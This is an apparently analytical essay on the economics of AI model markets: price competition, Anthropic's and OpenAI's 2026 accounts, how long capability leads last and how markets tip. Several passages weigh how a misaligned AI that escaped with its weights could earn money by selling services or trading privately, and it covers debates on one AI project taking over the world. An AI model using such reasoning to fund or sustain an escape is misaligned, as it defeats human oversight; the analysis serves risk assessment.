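Market shares can also indicate how much competition sellers face. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Du calculates that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 percent to 34 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. Du had no data on sales volumes and estimated the shares indirectly, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact values.

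In the Cournot example, five equal firms together still kept over half of a monopolist's profit. Markets for particular kinds of work are often more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues report concentration index values between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. But buyers paid only 17 cents per million input tokens for translation, against $1.40 for search engine optimisation. As in Bertrand's model, a seller with most of the translation market may still be unable to charge much.

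Du also divides models into price tiers. Prices of economy models, those under 50 cents per million input tokens, halved about every 1.1 years, and prices of mid-priced models halved about every 1.5 years. Du finds no clear trend for flagships, which cost over $5, and concludes that developers can charge extra for new abilities, especially lengthy reasoning before answering.

The flagship result rests on only 12 observations. It is also less informative than it appears, because a flagship leaves Du's tier when its price drops below $5, which limits how far prices within the tier can fall. Du's own figures show the price of OpenAI's general-purpose models falling from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 for GPT-4 Turbo, $5 for GPT-4o and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

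Flagship prices show that developers could keep launching expensive models while older abilities became cheap. OpenAI, for example, charged $75 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But competition sometimes arrived quickly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 in late 2024, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. That is plausible, though DeepSeek may also have had a cheaper design or accepted a loss to win customers.

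### Buyers who are unusually ready to switch

OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue. Its customers are disproportionately young firms and app developers. Programming accounts for almost half of its recent usage, and roleplay for about 15 percent. The data don't include ChatGPT use through ordinary subscriptions.

People use OpenRouter largely because they want access to several models. A firm that has settled on one developer can buy from it directly and avoid OpenRouter's 5.5 percent fee. So if even OpenRouter's customers respond weakly to price, a hospital or bank that has spent months testing and approving one model will probably respond less. On this point, the bias in the data strengthens the case against premise 2.

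Other biases work in the opposite direction. OpenRouter doesn't record usage by firms that run open-weight models on their own chips, so the true share of open-weight models may be higher. Large customers also negotiate private discounts, so developers can compete on price without changing their published prices. Most of these studies end in 2025, and buyers may have become harder to keep since then. Company accounts offer a more recent check.

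### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. A week later it added third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) details in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter operating result in the table is the half-year total minus the second-quarter result.

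| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.67 billion | −35% | about −12% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$0.97 billion | 8% | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.57 billion | −3% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and certain other non-cash expenses. The second quarter was the only profitable one of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). MarketWatch also reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but this figure is almost useless for judging the business. The loss arose mainly because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

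Computing is by far the largest cost. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That left 52 percent of revenue after computing. The gross margin would be higher than that if some of the computing went into training new models, but other direct costs, such as fees to cloud companies that resell Claude, would lower it.

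Either way, revenue per dollar of computing tripled within six months. If competition had been pushing prices down to the cost of computing, the ratio should have moved towards one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. Despite its operating losses, the company has so far spent little of its investors' money.

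The improvement stopped in the third quarter, when operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic attributes its loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

To secure cheaper capacity, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. It must pay $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such spending.

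### OpenAI and the suppliers of computing

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted margin was about −109 percent, compared with 15 percent for Anthropic.

The two margins are not perfectly comparable because each company chooses its own adjustments. Companies also count revenue differently. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and Anthropic makes a profit of $15. Anthropic's margin is then 15 percent, but it would be about 19 percent if it counted only the $80 it received.

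Neither these differences nor competition on price comes close to explaining the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same businesses, so a general fall in prices should hurt both. To cover its costs, OpenAI would have needed to more than double its prices without losing any customers. Much of its spending must go on things that current paying customers do not fund, such as training, new capacity and ChatGPT's many free users.

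Chip suppliers have earned far more on each dollar of sales. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a gross margin of 75 percent and an operating margin of about 62 percent in its fiscal year to January 2025. Its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106 percent higher than a year earlier, according to The Information (2026). These figures fit the prediction that owners of scarce inputs take much of the surplus.

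Nvidia also has reason to want models to become interchangeable, since cheaper models lead people to use more computing. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. The Information describes the purchase as a way to build up open-source AI to counter Anthropic.

### Price cuts and spending on growth

An AI developer may lose money because rivals force its prices down to the cost of serving customers, or because it spends heavily on future models and capacity. Only the first kind of loss supports premise 4. Such price competition would leave a developer with almost no revenue after paying for the computing its customers use, whereas a developer investing in growth can have plenty left and still lose money because it invests more than that amount.

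Price competition intensified in 2026. In the third quarter, price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competitors slashing prices to win customers may have caused this. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic priced new versions of Claude Sonnet the same as the old ones.

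The price cuts and the donation charges were each large enough to turn a profit into the operating loss of $567 million. The price cuts accounted for $600 million, and the donation charges were more than three times as large. The extra expense of short-term computing was probably large enough too, since it would have equaled the loss if that computing cost just 13 percent more than computing under long-term contracts.

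The price cuts were small compared with Anthropic's sales. They reduced revenue by about a tenth of the amount that higher usage added. If prices fell by the same proportion every quarter, they would be about 13 percent lower after a year, whereas economy models have halved in price in little more than a year. If the lower prices led some customers to buy more, the loss of revenue was less than $600 million.

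The money Anthropic spent on short-term computing is harder to classify. Anthropic bought it to keep up with growth, but if it needed this capacity to serve its newest customers, the higher price was the marginal cost of serving them. Its margin on those customers may have been much thinner than its average margin. Even then, the missing profit went to the owners of scarce chips, not to buyers through lower prices.

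Developers are partly forced to keep spending on new models, because a leading model usually stays on top for only a few months and a developer that stopped training would soon lose customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI becomes able to improve itself. Developers may be like the three Cournot sellers whose training costs used up their whole gross margin. Competition would then erode their profits by raising what they must spend on quality, with only a modest effect on prices.

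Prices could come under more pressure once sellers have spare computing capacity. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's original prospectus, 70 percent of them non-cancellable. If demand grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, it will have to pay for computing it doesn't use, and selling that capacity at almost any price will be better than leaving it idle. If its rivals are in the same position, the result could be much closer to Bertrand's price war than anything in the 2026 accounts.

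For now, price cuts explain only a small part of Anthropic's third-quarter loss, and OpenAI's loss is far too large for price cuts to be the main cause. But a misaligned AI that escaped and sold its services on its own would benefit little from wide margins on well-known models. It would have to rent computing at short notice, which costs more, and as an unknown seller it could probably charge no more than the hosts of open-weight models do.

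## Capability leads and how long they last

Premise 1 is that many AI systems reach similar capability, but it doesn't specify how soon. The seller with the best system earns rent until a rival catches up, so the argument depends on how long capability leads last and on how many sellers there are.

### What a lead is worth

The extra profit from a lead is roughly the price premium times annual sales times the length of the lead in years. Suppose buyers would spend $100 billion a year on AI models at the price of the second-best one, and the leader can charge all of them 30 percent more. The leader then earns an extra $30 billion a year, so if rivals catch up in three months, it earns an extra $7.5 billion in total.

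Even if rivals match each of the leader's models within three months, the leader keeps collecting $30 billion a year as long as it has a better model ready each time. It never has to sell at the rivals' price.

A leader's profit depends on how much it spends to stay ahead. Suppose the lead brings in $30 billion a year, and keeping it takes four new models a year at $5 billion each. A single leader spends $20 billion and keeps $10 billion. If two developers each spend $20 billion and each leads half the time, each collects $15 billion and loses $5 billion a year.

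The formula should count only sales for which the better model makes a difference. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes how costs fall steeply once an open-weight model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A misaligned AI with the best model in the world might earn a very large premium for designing drugs, but it would earn none for bookkeeping if the second-best model already kept books without mistakes.

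### The share that innovators keep

Past innovators kept little of the value they created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in US businesses outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of it between 1948 and 2001.

When an innovation lowers the cost of producing something, the innovator can keep part of the saving as extra profit, and the rest reaches buyers through lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the saving. He did this by comparing productivity growth, which measures the savings, with what businesses earned above a normal return. He judged that the innovators' share then shrank by about 20 percent a year as others copied them, while buyers continued to benefit from the saving.

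If the saving continues indefinitely and *r* is the discount rate, an innovator whose initial share *a* shrinks at rate *d* keeps this fraction of the total value:

*a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*)

With *a* at 7 percent, *d* at 20 percent and a discount rate of 9 percent, for example, the result is 2.2 percent.

The figure may not apply to AI. Productivity growth includes many gains that nobody could have charged for, such as better management and published science, so the average is a poor guide to what a firm selling a secret technology would keep. AI developers keep their best weights secret and charge for every use, which could make their initial share much larger than 7 percent. But their advantage probably fades faster. If a developer at first kept half of the saving and its share then halved every year, it would end up with about 6 percent of the total.

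### Gaps between models in late 2026

The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one shows roughly how long a developer can sell an ability before anyone with enough chips can offer it too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this delay by finding the first day when a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open-weight model. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

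The 93-day lag includes the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights. It was 64 days at publication and grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Competition started before publication, because Moonshot sold access to the model from October 23. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Buyers could get a similar score from Moonshot only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach Kimi's level.

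The lag has varied a good deal. Raschka finds 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index, shows lags ranging from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

How long a lead lasts also depends on the kind of work. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch in October, found a lag of six to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

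Public tests may make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can train its model towards a public test, even by accident if the questions are in its training data. A customer's own work is more like a private test, so for many buyers the leader may stay ahead longer than public scores suggest.

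Closed developers also have only small leads over one another. Willison reports that in October Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each at 53. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* on the same day that GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Opus 5.5 on Epoch's index. Since the ranking of the top models depends on who is testing, none of them can have much of a lead in general capability.

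Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 had 166. The earlier lead had lasted only weeks, but Anthropic, which moved ahead, had already shared it.

### How quickly a model loses its market

Test scores do not show how much money a lead brings in. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter for 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its web pages. They tracked each version's share of all spending on paid models, starting in the fifth week after launch to give buyers time to adopt it.

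A version counted as frontier if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of all versions on sale. The median frontier version lost half of its share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and 96 percent within a year. A version loses value because better alternatives arrive. Its weights never change, so it does not wear out as a machine would.

In the lead formula, sales shrank while the premium stayed the same, since list prices hardly changed. A frontier version's share in programming halved in nine weeks. Halving took seven months in roleplay, and in translation the share did not decline over the first year.

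Zhang and colleagues explain the differences with a simple model of demand, in which a version's share shrinks at the rate

θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s* is the version's own share and *g* is the yearly growth in rivals' capability. They estimate θ at 2.74 and *g* at 1.03 standard deviations a year. For a version with 1.6 percent of the market, the formula gives a rate of decline of 2.78, which means its share falls by 94 percent in a year. Across twelve kinds of work, the formula predicted the rate of decline well on average, though it failed for translation. By the same reasoning, a developer with 27 percent of the market that stopped releasing new models would lose seven eighths of its share within a year.

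A frontier version can lose market share without losing much revenue. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale earned only 8 percent less than at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen 67 to 78 percent. Zhang and colleagues also expect companies with long-term contracts to switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

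Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and newer versions from the same developer took a tenth to a third, depending on the model of demand. Because the market was growing, this is consistent with the evidence that new releases draw existing users mainly from the same developer's older versions.

Developers keep their advantage much longer than individual models do. When a release moved a developer ahead, the developer gained an average of 0.51 standard deviations on the five leading developers. That gain shrank to 0.33 standard deviations after six months and 0.20 after a year. Its estimated half-life is about 11 months, but the plausible range is six months to four years. The developer's extra revenue showed no measurable decline within the year, though this estimate is also imprecise.

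Anthropic came closest to renewing a lead without a break. It had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, with between a third and two thirds of the total. Its typical frontier model came out a week after a rival's, but it kept its revenue lead by releasing models soon after rivals did, and customers evidently did not leave in the meantime.

It is less clear whether the race was profitable. For ten closed models with known or estimated training costs, Zhang and colleagues calculate that lifetime revenue, at a 60 percent margin, came to a median of 2.6 times the cost of the final training run, with a range of 0.1 to 28 times. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent over ten times as much on computing for research in 2025 as on the final training runs of the models they released that year. The typical model therefore earned enough to cover its final training run, but probably not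 its share of research costs.

A misaligned AI that escaped with a copy of its weights would, like any single model version, have to earn most of its rent within a few months unless it could improve itself or train a successor. Each new model release would also give a competitor, such as Beta in Xu and Shulman's example, less reason to buy the weights.

### Copying, leaks and models held back

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a better model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This avoids much of the costly trial and error that went into the better model. Distillation works better for catching up than for taking the lead, because the answers contain only what the better model can already do.

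American developers have long accused Chinese ones of relying on distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes how the American developers strengthened their defences against it in 2026, with support from three US security agencies. Chinese developers then released no notable flagship for about two months, and critics concluded that they could not keep up without distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the pause, and Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3.

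佘 calls this the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. It is good evidence against that sweeping claim, but it does not show how much K3.1 Pro owed to distillation, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences went up or found a way around them. Moonshot credits the gains of its previous model, K3, to original design changes.

Ideas also spread when researchers publish papers or change employers, and every open-weight release shows rivals how its makers built the model. Anthropic takes such leaks seriously. When METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied the company's research in 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D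 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Developers can lengthen a lead by delaying a model's release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score with private models before any public model did. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, the developer has had the capability to itself for six months rather than three.

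A private model brings in no money from customers, though, so its owner can profit only by using it, for example in research or trading. Selling access can also bring in user feedback, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train on it directly. A follower with few users could not copy this advantage, however good its engineers were.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how far one project can get ahead

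In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, and they debated it again in person in 2011. If Yudkowsky is right that one could, the lead formula can omit the price premium, because the winner could soon enter most industries at lower cost than the firms already there.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can emerge suddenly and "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public its first mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video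 conferencing. But the team didn't displace anyone, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson doubted that a visit to the future would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team cannot produce them all, and it cannot easily join such a community while keeping its own work secret.

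Hanson then said that the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they need inputs from each other. In his reading of history, the first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other, whereas farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly because information had become harder to contain. He expected AI to follow the later pattern, with many firms sharing the gains.

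Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought Engelbart failed because a mouse did not make the engineers who used it much better at inventing, so each round of improvement still happened at human speed. An AI that improved its own design would become better at inventing further improvements. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies out below a certain threshold and multiplies by itself just above it. The first project to cross such a threshold might need only a short lead over the second.

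Yudkowsky also cited evolution as evidence that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference in ability. Human brains resemble those of chimpanzees in most respects, yet humans dominate the planet. Hanson replied that much of the human advantage came from culture, which lets people pool what they learn, and that this again favours large communities over lone projects.

In 2023, Hanson again argued that a runaway AI venture would have to stop every other venture from using its key innovation throughout the period of explosive growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that a superintelligent AI could build its own economy from scratch, whatever everyone else was doing. Hanson replied in a comment that an AI becomes so superior only after it has pulled ahead, so its superiority cannot explain how it got there. This is a sound reply to this objection, but it does not address an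 AI that is slightly better at research than its rivals and extends its lead gradually.

Much of what has happened since fits Hanson's picture. Several companies are within months of each other, and even the leaders depend on outside firms for chips. When large jumps came, more than one developer made them. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

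Yudkowsky has done better on other points. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and thought AI would need a great deal of such content. Developers instead got broad abilities from general learning methods and increasing amounts of computing power. AI has also started to do AI research, which recursive self-improvement requires.

### When AI speeds up AI research

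The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR. A small team spent 11 weeks in 2026 interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on tests, computing and staff. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The central measurement, an index of test scores, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the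 speed-up. The evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Faster research prolongs a leader's rents only if its rivals don't speed up too. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its research doubles in speed. If its rival continues at the old rate, after a year the gap is equal to 15 months of progress at that rate, and still growing. If the rival's research also doubles in speed, the rival may still be three months behind. Those three months now contain twice as much progress, so buyers might pay a higher premium, but the lead lasts no longer than before.

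So far followers seem to have kept up. Zhang and colleagues find that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026, a period that includes about seven months of the faster growth at Anthropic. However, the figures cover only models released by then, so an advantage inside Anthropic would show up later or not at all.

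Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a project can prevail without leaping ahead overnight if technology changes enough during its head start. In the industrial age, a few decades of technological progress could determine whether an army was able to resist an invader. If AI made technology advance 20 times as fast, a lead of a year and a half would equal 30 years at the old rate.

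The argument is strongest for things that depend mainly on software, such as hacking. Weapons and factories take time to build however good the designs are, and a leader could lose much of a short head start while waiting for them. Still, the argument reveals a weakness in premise 1 that is easy to miss in market data. A rival that is always three months behind looks like a close competitor to someone buying a chatbot, but three months could be decisive if enough happens in that time.

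### Trading on a private advantage

Financial markets might be the most direct way for a misaligned AI to turn a hidden capability lead into money. A trader needs only an account and some capital, and can keep its methods secret, whereas a seller of services has to find customers, and its success attracts imitators.

A capability lead matters most in financial markets. A trader beats the market by knowing more or reacting faster than whoever takes the other side of the trade, and gains at their expense. If every trader improves by the same amount, none of them earns more than before.

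In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how quickly such an advantage disappears once others know of it. They examined 97 company characteristics that academic studies had linked to higher or lower stock returns. Trading on these characteristics earned 26 percent less after the original data ended but before publication than in the period originally studied, and 58 percent less after publication. Statistical luck in the original results accounts for at most the first 26 points of the decline, and they estimate that investors who read the studies and traded on them caused the other 32.

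After publication, 42 percent of the original return remained, before trading costs. The return shrank least among stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where competitors have less to gain from making the same trades.

Capability leads last longer when they rest on secrets. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned an average of about 66 percent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). The fund has long been closed to outside investors, and it regularly paid out profits to stay at around $10 billion, since larger trades would have moved prices against it. At that size and return, a fund makes about $6.6 billion a year, a little less than the leader in the first example earned in three months.

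Evidence on AI traders is more limited. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, later revised), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that a language model could predict stock returns from news headlines, but that the profits declined as more people adopted such models. The argument implies such a decline when many traders can use the same AI.

In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for a little over two weeks. Two made money, with the better one gaining about 22 percent, and the other four lost between about 30 and 63 percent. The models traded with borrowed money and the contest was short, so luck could explain most of the differences. Developers have since replaced all six models. The owner of a model with a real advantage would also earn more by trading privately than by entering it in a public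 contest.

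## Network effects, switching costs and dominant firms

A better product earns rent until rivals match it, but some firms stay dominant long after rivals offer something just as good. This has four common causes. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Economies of scale lower a firm's average cost as it sells more. User data lets a firm improve its product by learning how earlier customers used it. Switching costs are the money, time or data that customers lose by changing supplier, and they keep customers with a firm they would no longer choose if they were starting afresh.

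The first three can make a market tip, meaning one firm ends up with almost all the customers. Switching costs mostly preserve whatever lead a firm already has.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of network effects. A telephone is worth more when more people own one. A popular computer attracts more software, and a common make of car has more garages that can repair it.

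Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that chance events can lock an economy into one technology even if another would have served it better. Suppose two online marketplaces, A and B, connect small firms with AI bookkeepers. Half of all customers would pay $10 a month more for A's design, and the other half would pay $10 a month more for B's. Each customer who has already joined a marketplace makes it worth 10 cents a month more to the next customer, because more bookkeepers then offer their services there. Customers arrive one at a time in random order and stay with the marketplace they first join.

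At first everyone joins the marketplace they prefer, so each newcomer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. But once A is more than 100 customers ahead, its larger size is worth over $10 a month, and people who prefer B's design join A too. From then on A gets every newcomer, as B would if it got that far ahead. One of them is certain to build such a lead eventually, after about 10,000 customers on average. A marketplace that is 50 customers ahead has a 75 percent chance of winning, although it is no better than its rival. Once the winner leads by 1,000 customers, it can charge almost $90 a month more than the loser and still attract every newcomer.

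This market tips when one marketplace's lead reaches the strength of people's tastes divided by the value of each extra user, which here is $10 divided by 10 cents, or 100. If tastes were twice as strong, a marketplace would need a lead of 200, which would take about 40,000 customers on average. If extra users stopped adding value after the first 50, size would never be worth more than $5 and both marketplaces would survive. Multihoming, or using several competing suppliers at once, also prevents tipping. If every bookkeeper joined both marketplaces, customers would find the same bookkeepers on either, so a lead would add no value.

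*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* covers the case where each extra user makes a product less attractive, for example because it gets crowded. One product's lead then shrinks whenever it grows too large, so neither product can win permanently.

Arthur's customers, in this simple version, consider only how many users each product already has. Katz and Shapiro's look ahead, and in equilibrium they correctly predict how large each network will be. If everyone expects one firm to dominate, people will pay more for its product, and so it does dominate. Suppose *A* is the most that anyone would pay, above cost, for a product with no other users, and *v*(*y*) is the value that a network of *y* users adds for each of them. An outcome in which *k* firms share the market equally and all the others sell nothing is possible if and only if

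*v*(*A*/*k*) ≥ *A*/*k*

In the model's units, *A* is also the number of people who would buy at cost if there were no network. If *A* is 100, one firm can have the market to itself only when 100 users make the product worth at least $100 more to each of them. However strong the network effect is, the firms could also end up sharing the market equally, so even when one firm could dominate, expectations determine whether it does.

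Compatibility removes the advantage of size. If users of every firm's product can deal with one another, all the firms share one network, and the market approaches perfect competition as the number of firms grows. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while small ones tend to favour it. A large firm can refuse to join a common standard, but a rival can sometimes build an adapter without its help. For example, in the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's.

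Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have applied this theory too freely, because ownership and contracts can often solve the problem. If marketplace B were better, for example, its owner could pay A's customers to move. This makes permanent lock-in to a much worse product less likely, but it does little to help a newcomer that is only as good as the leader.

AI models have weak network effects. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join. Routing tools that let a program call any developer's model also make switching easier, much as Honeywell's adapter did. Some businesses run by AI may have stronger network effects. A bookkeeper's clients have no reason to care how many other clients it has, but people using a marketplace, payment system or social network do care how many others use it.

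### Training costs and the size of the market

Economies of scale lead to a single seller when the market is too small to cover the fixed costs of two. Multihoming and compatibility do little to prevent this. Higher demand can prevent it, and so can buyers wanting products so different that one firm can't supply them all.

Korinek and Vipra divide a model's costs into a fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost of running it. Because one model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, a developer can spread the training cost over many industries. Spending on computing for leading models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years, so a market that stayed the same size would have supported fewer and fewer developers.

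In the Cournot example, the market could support three sellers when training cost $1 million a year, but only one when it cost $3 million and demand was the same.

Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether training costs or expected profits would grow faster. Their first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Demand has also grown quickly since then. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Goldstein and Salib point out that followers can train a nearly equal model cheaply, which also counts against natural monopoly.

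The present number of competitors may not last. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms entered and lost money for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly rents. So many firms had entered because each hoped to be a survivor. One would therefore expect fierce competition and heavy losses early on in a market that later tips, as well as in one that stays competitive.

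### Learning from users

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two kinds of learning. Google Maps learns across users, since data from each driver's phone improves the traffic forecast for other drivers. A Nest thermostat learns within one household, and what it learns makes that household reluctant to replace it.

In one model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price, and each firm's product improves with the number of customers it has served, up to a limit. When what a firm learns from one customer improves its product for the others, the firm that wins in one period also wins in every later one. Once both firms have learned all they can, the better firm's margin per customer equals the difference in value between the two products. Two firms that end up equally good therefore make no profit, as in Bertrand's model.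 A firm has a lasting advantage only if its rival never gets enough data or makes worse use of it.

A firm that starts with no data can still profitably take clients from an established one if its product could eventually become better. Suppose an established AI bookkeeper is worth $30 a month to each client and no longer improves with more data. A newcomer is worth $20 a month now but would be worth $34 after a year with the same clients. Both have the same running costs. If the incumbent charges only its costs, the newcomer must charge $10 a month below cost to win clients, so it loses $120 per client in the first year. After that it can earn $4 a month per client, which recovers the loss in two and a half years, ignoring interest. If its product would never be worth more than $30, it could never recover the loss.

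The winning firm makes more profit when it learns across users than when it learns from each user separately. In the second case, a customer whose own data improve the product has reason to want a strong alternative supplier later, so the firm has to offer a lower price.

The two kinds of learning together can produce a true network effect. Google's search engine learns from all its users and also learns what each one is looking for. People then want to start with the search engine they expect others to choose, because switching later would mean losing what their first one had learned about them. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from a network effect even though anyone can try Bing for free. But in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they write that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers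 in.

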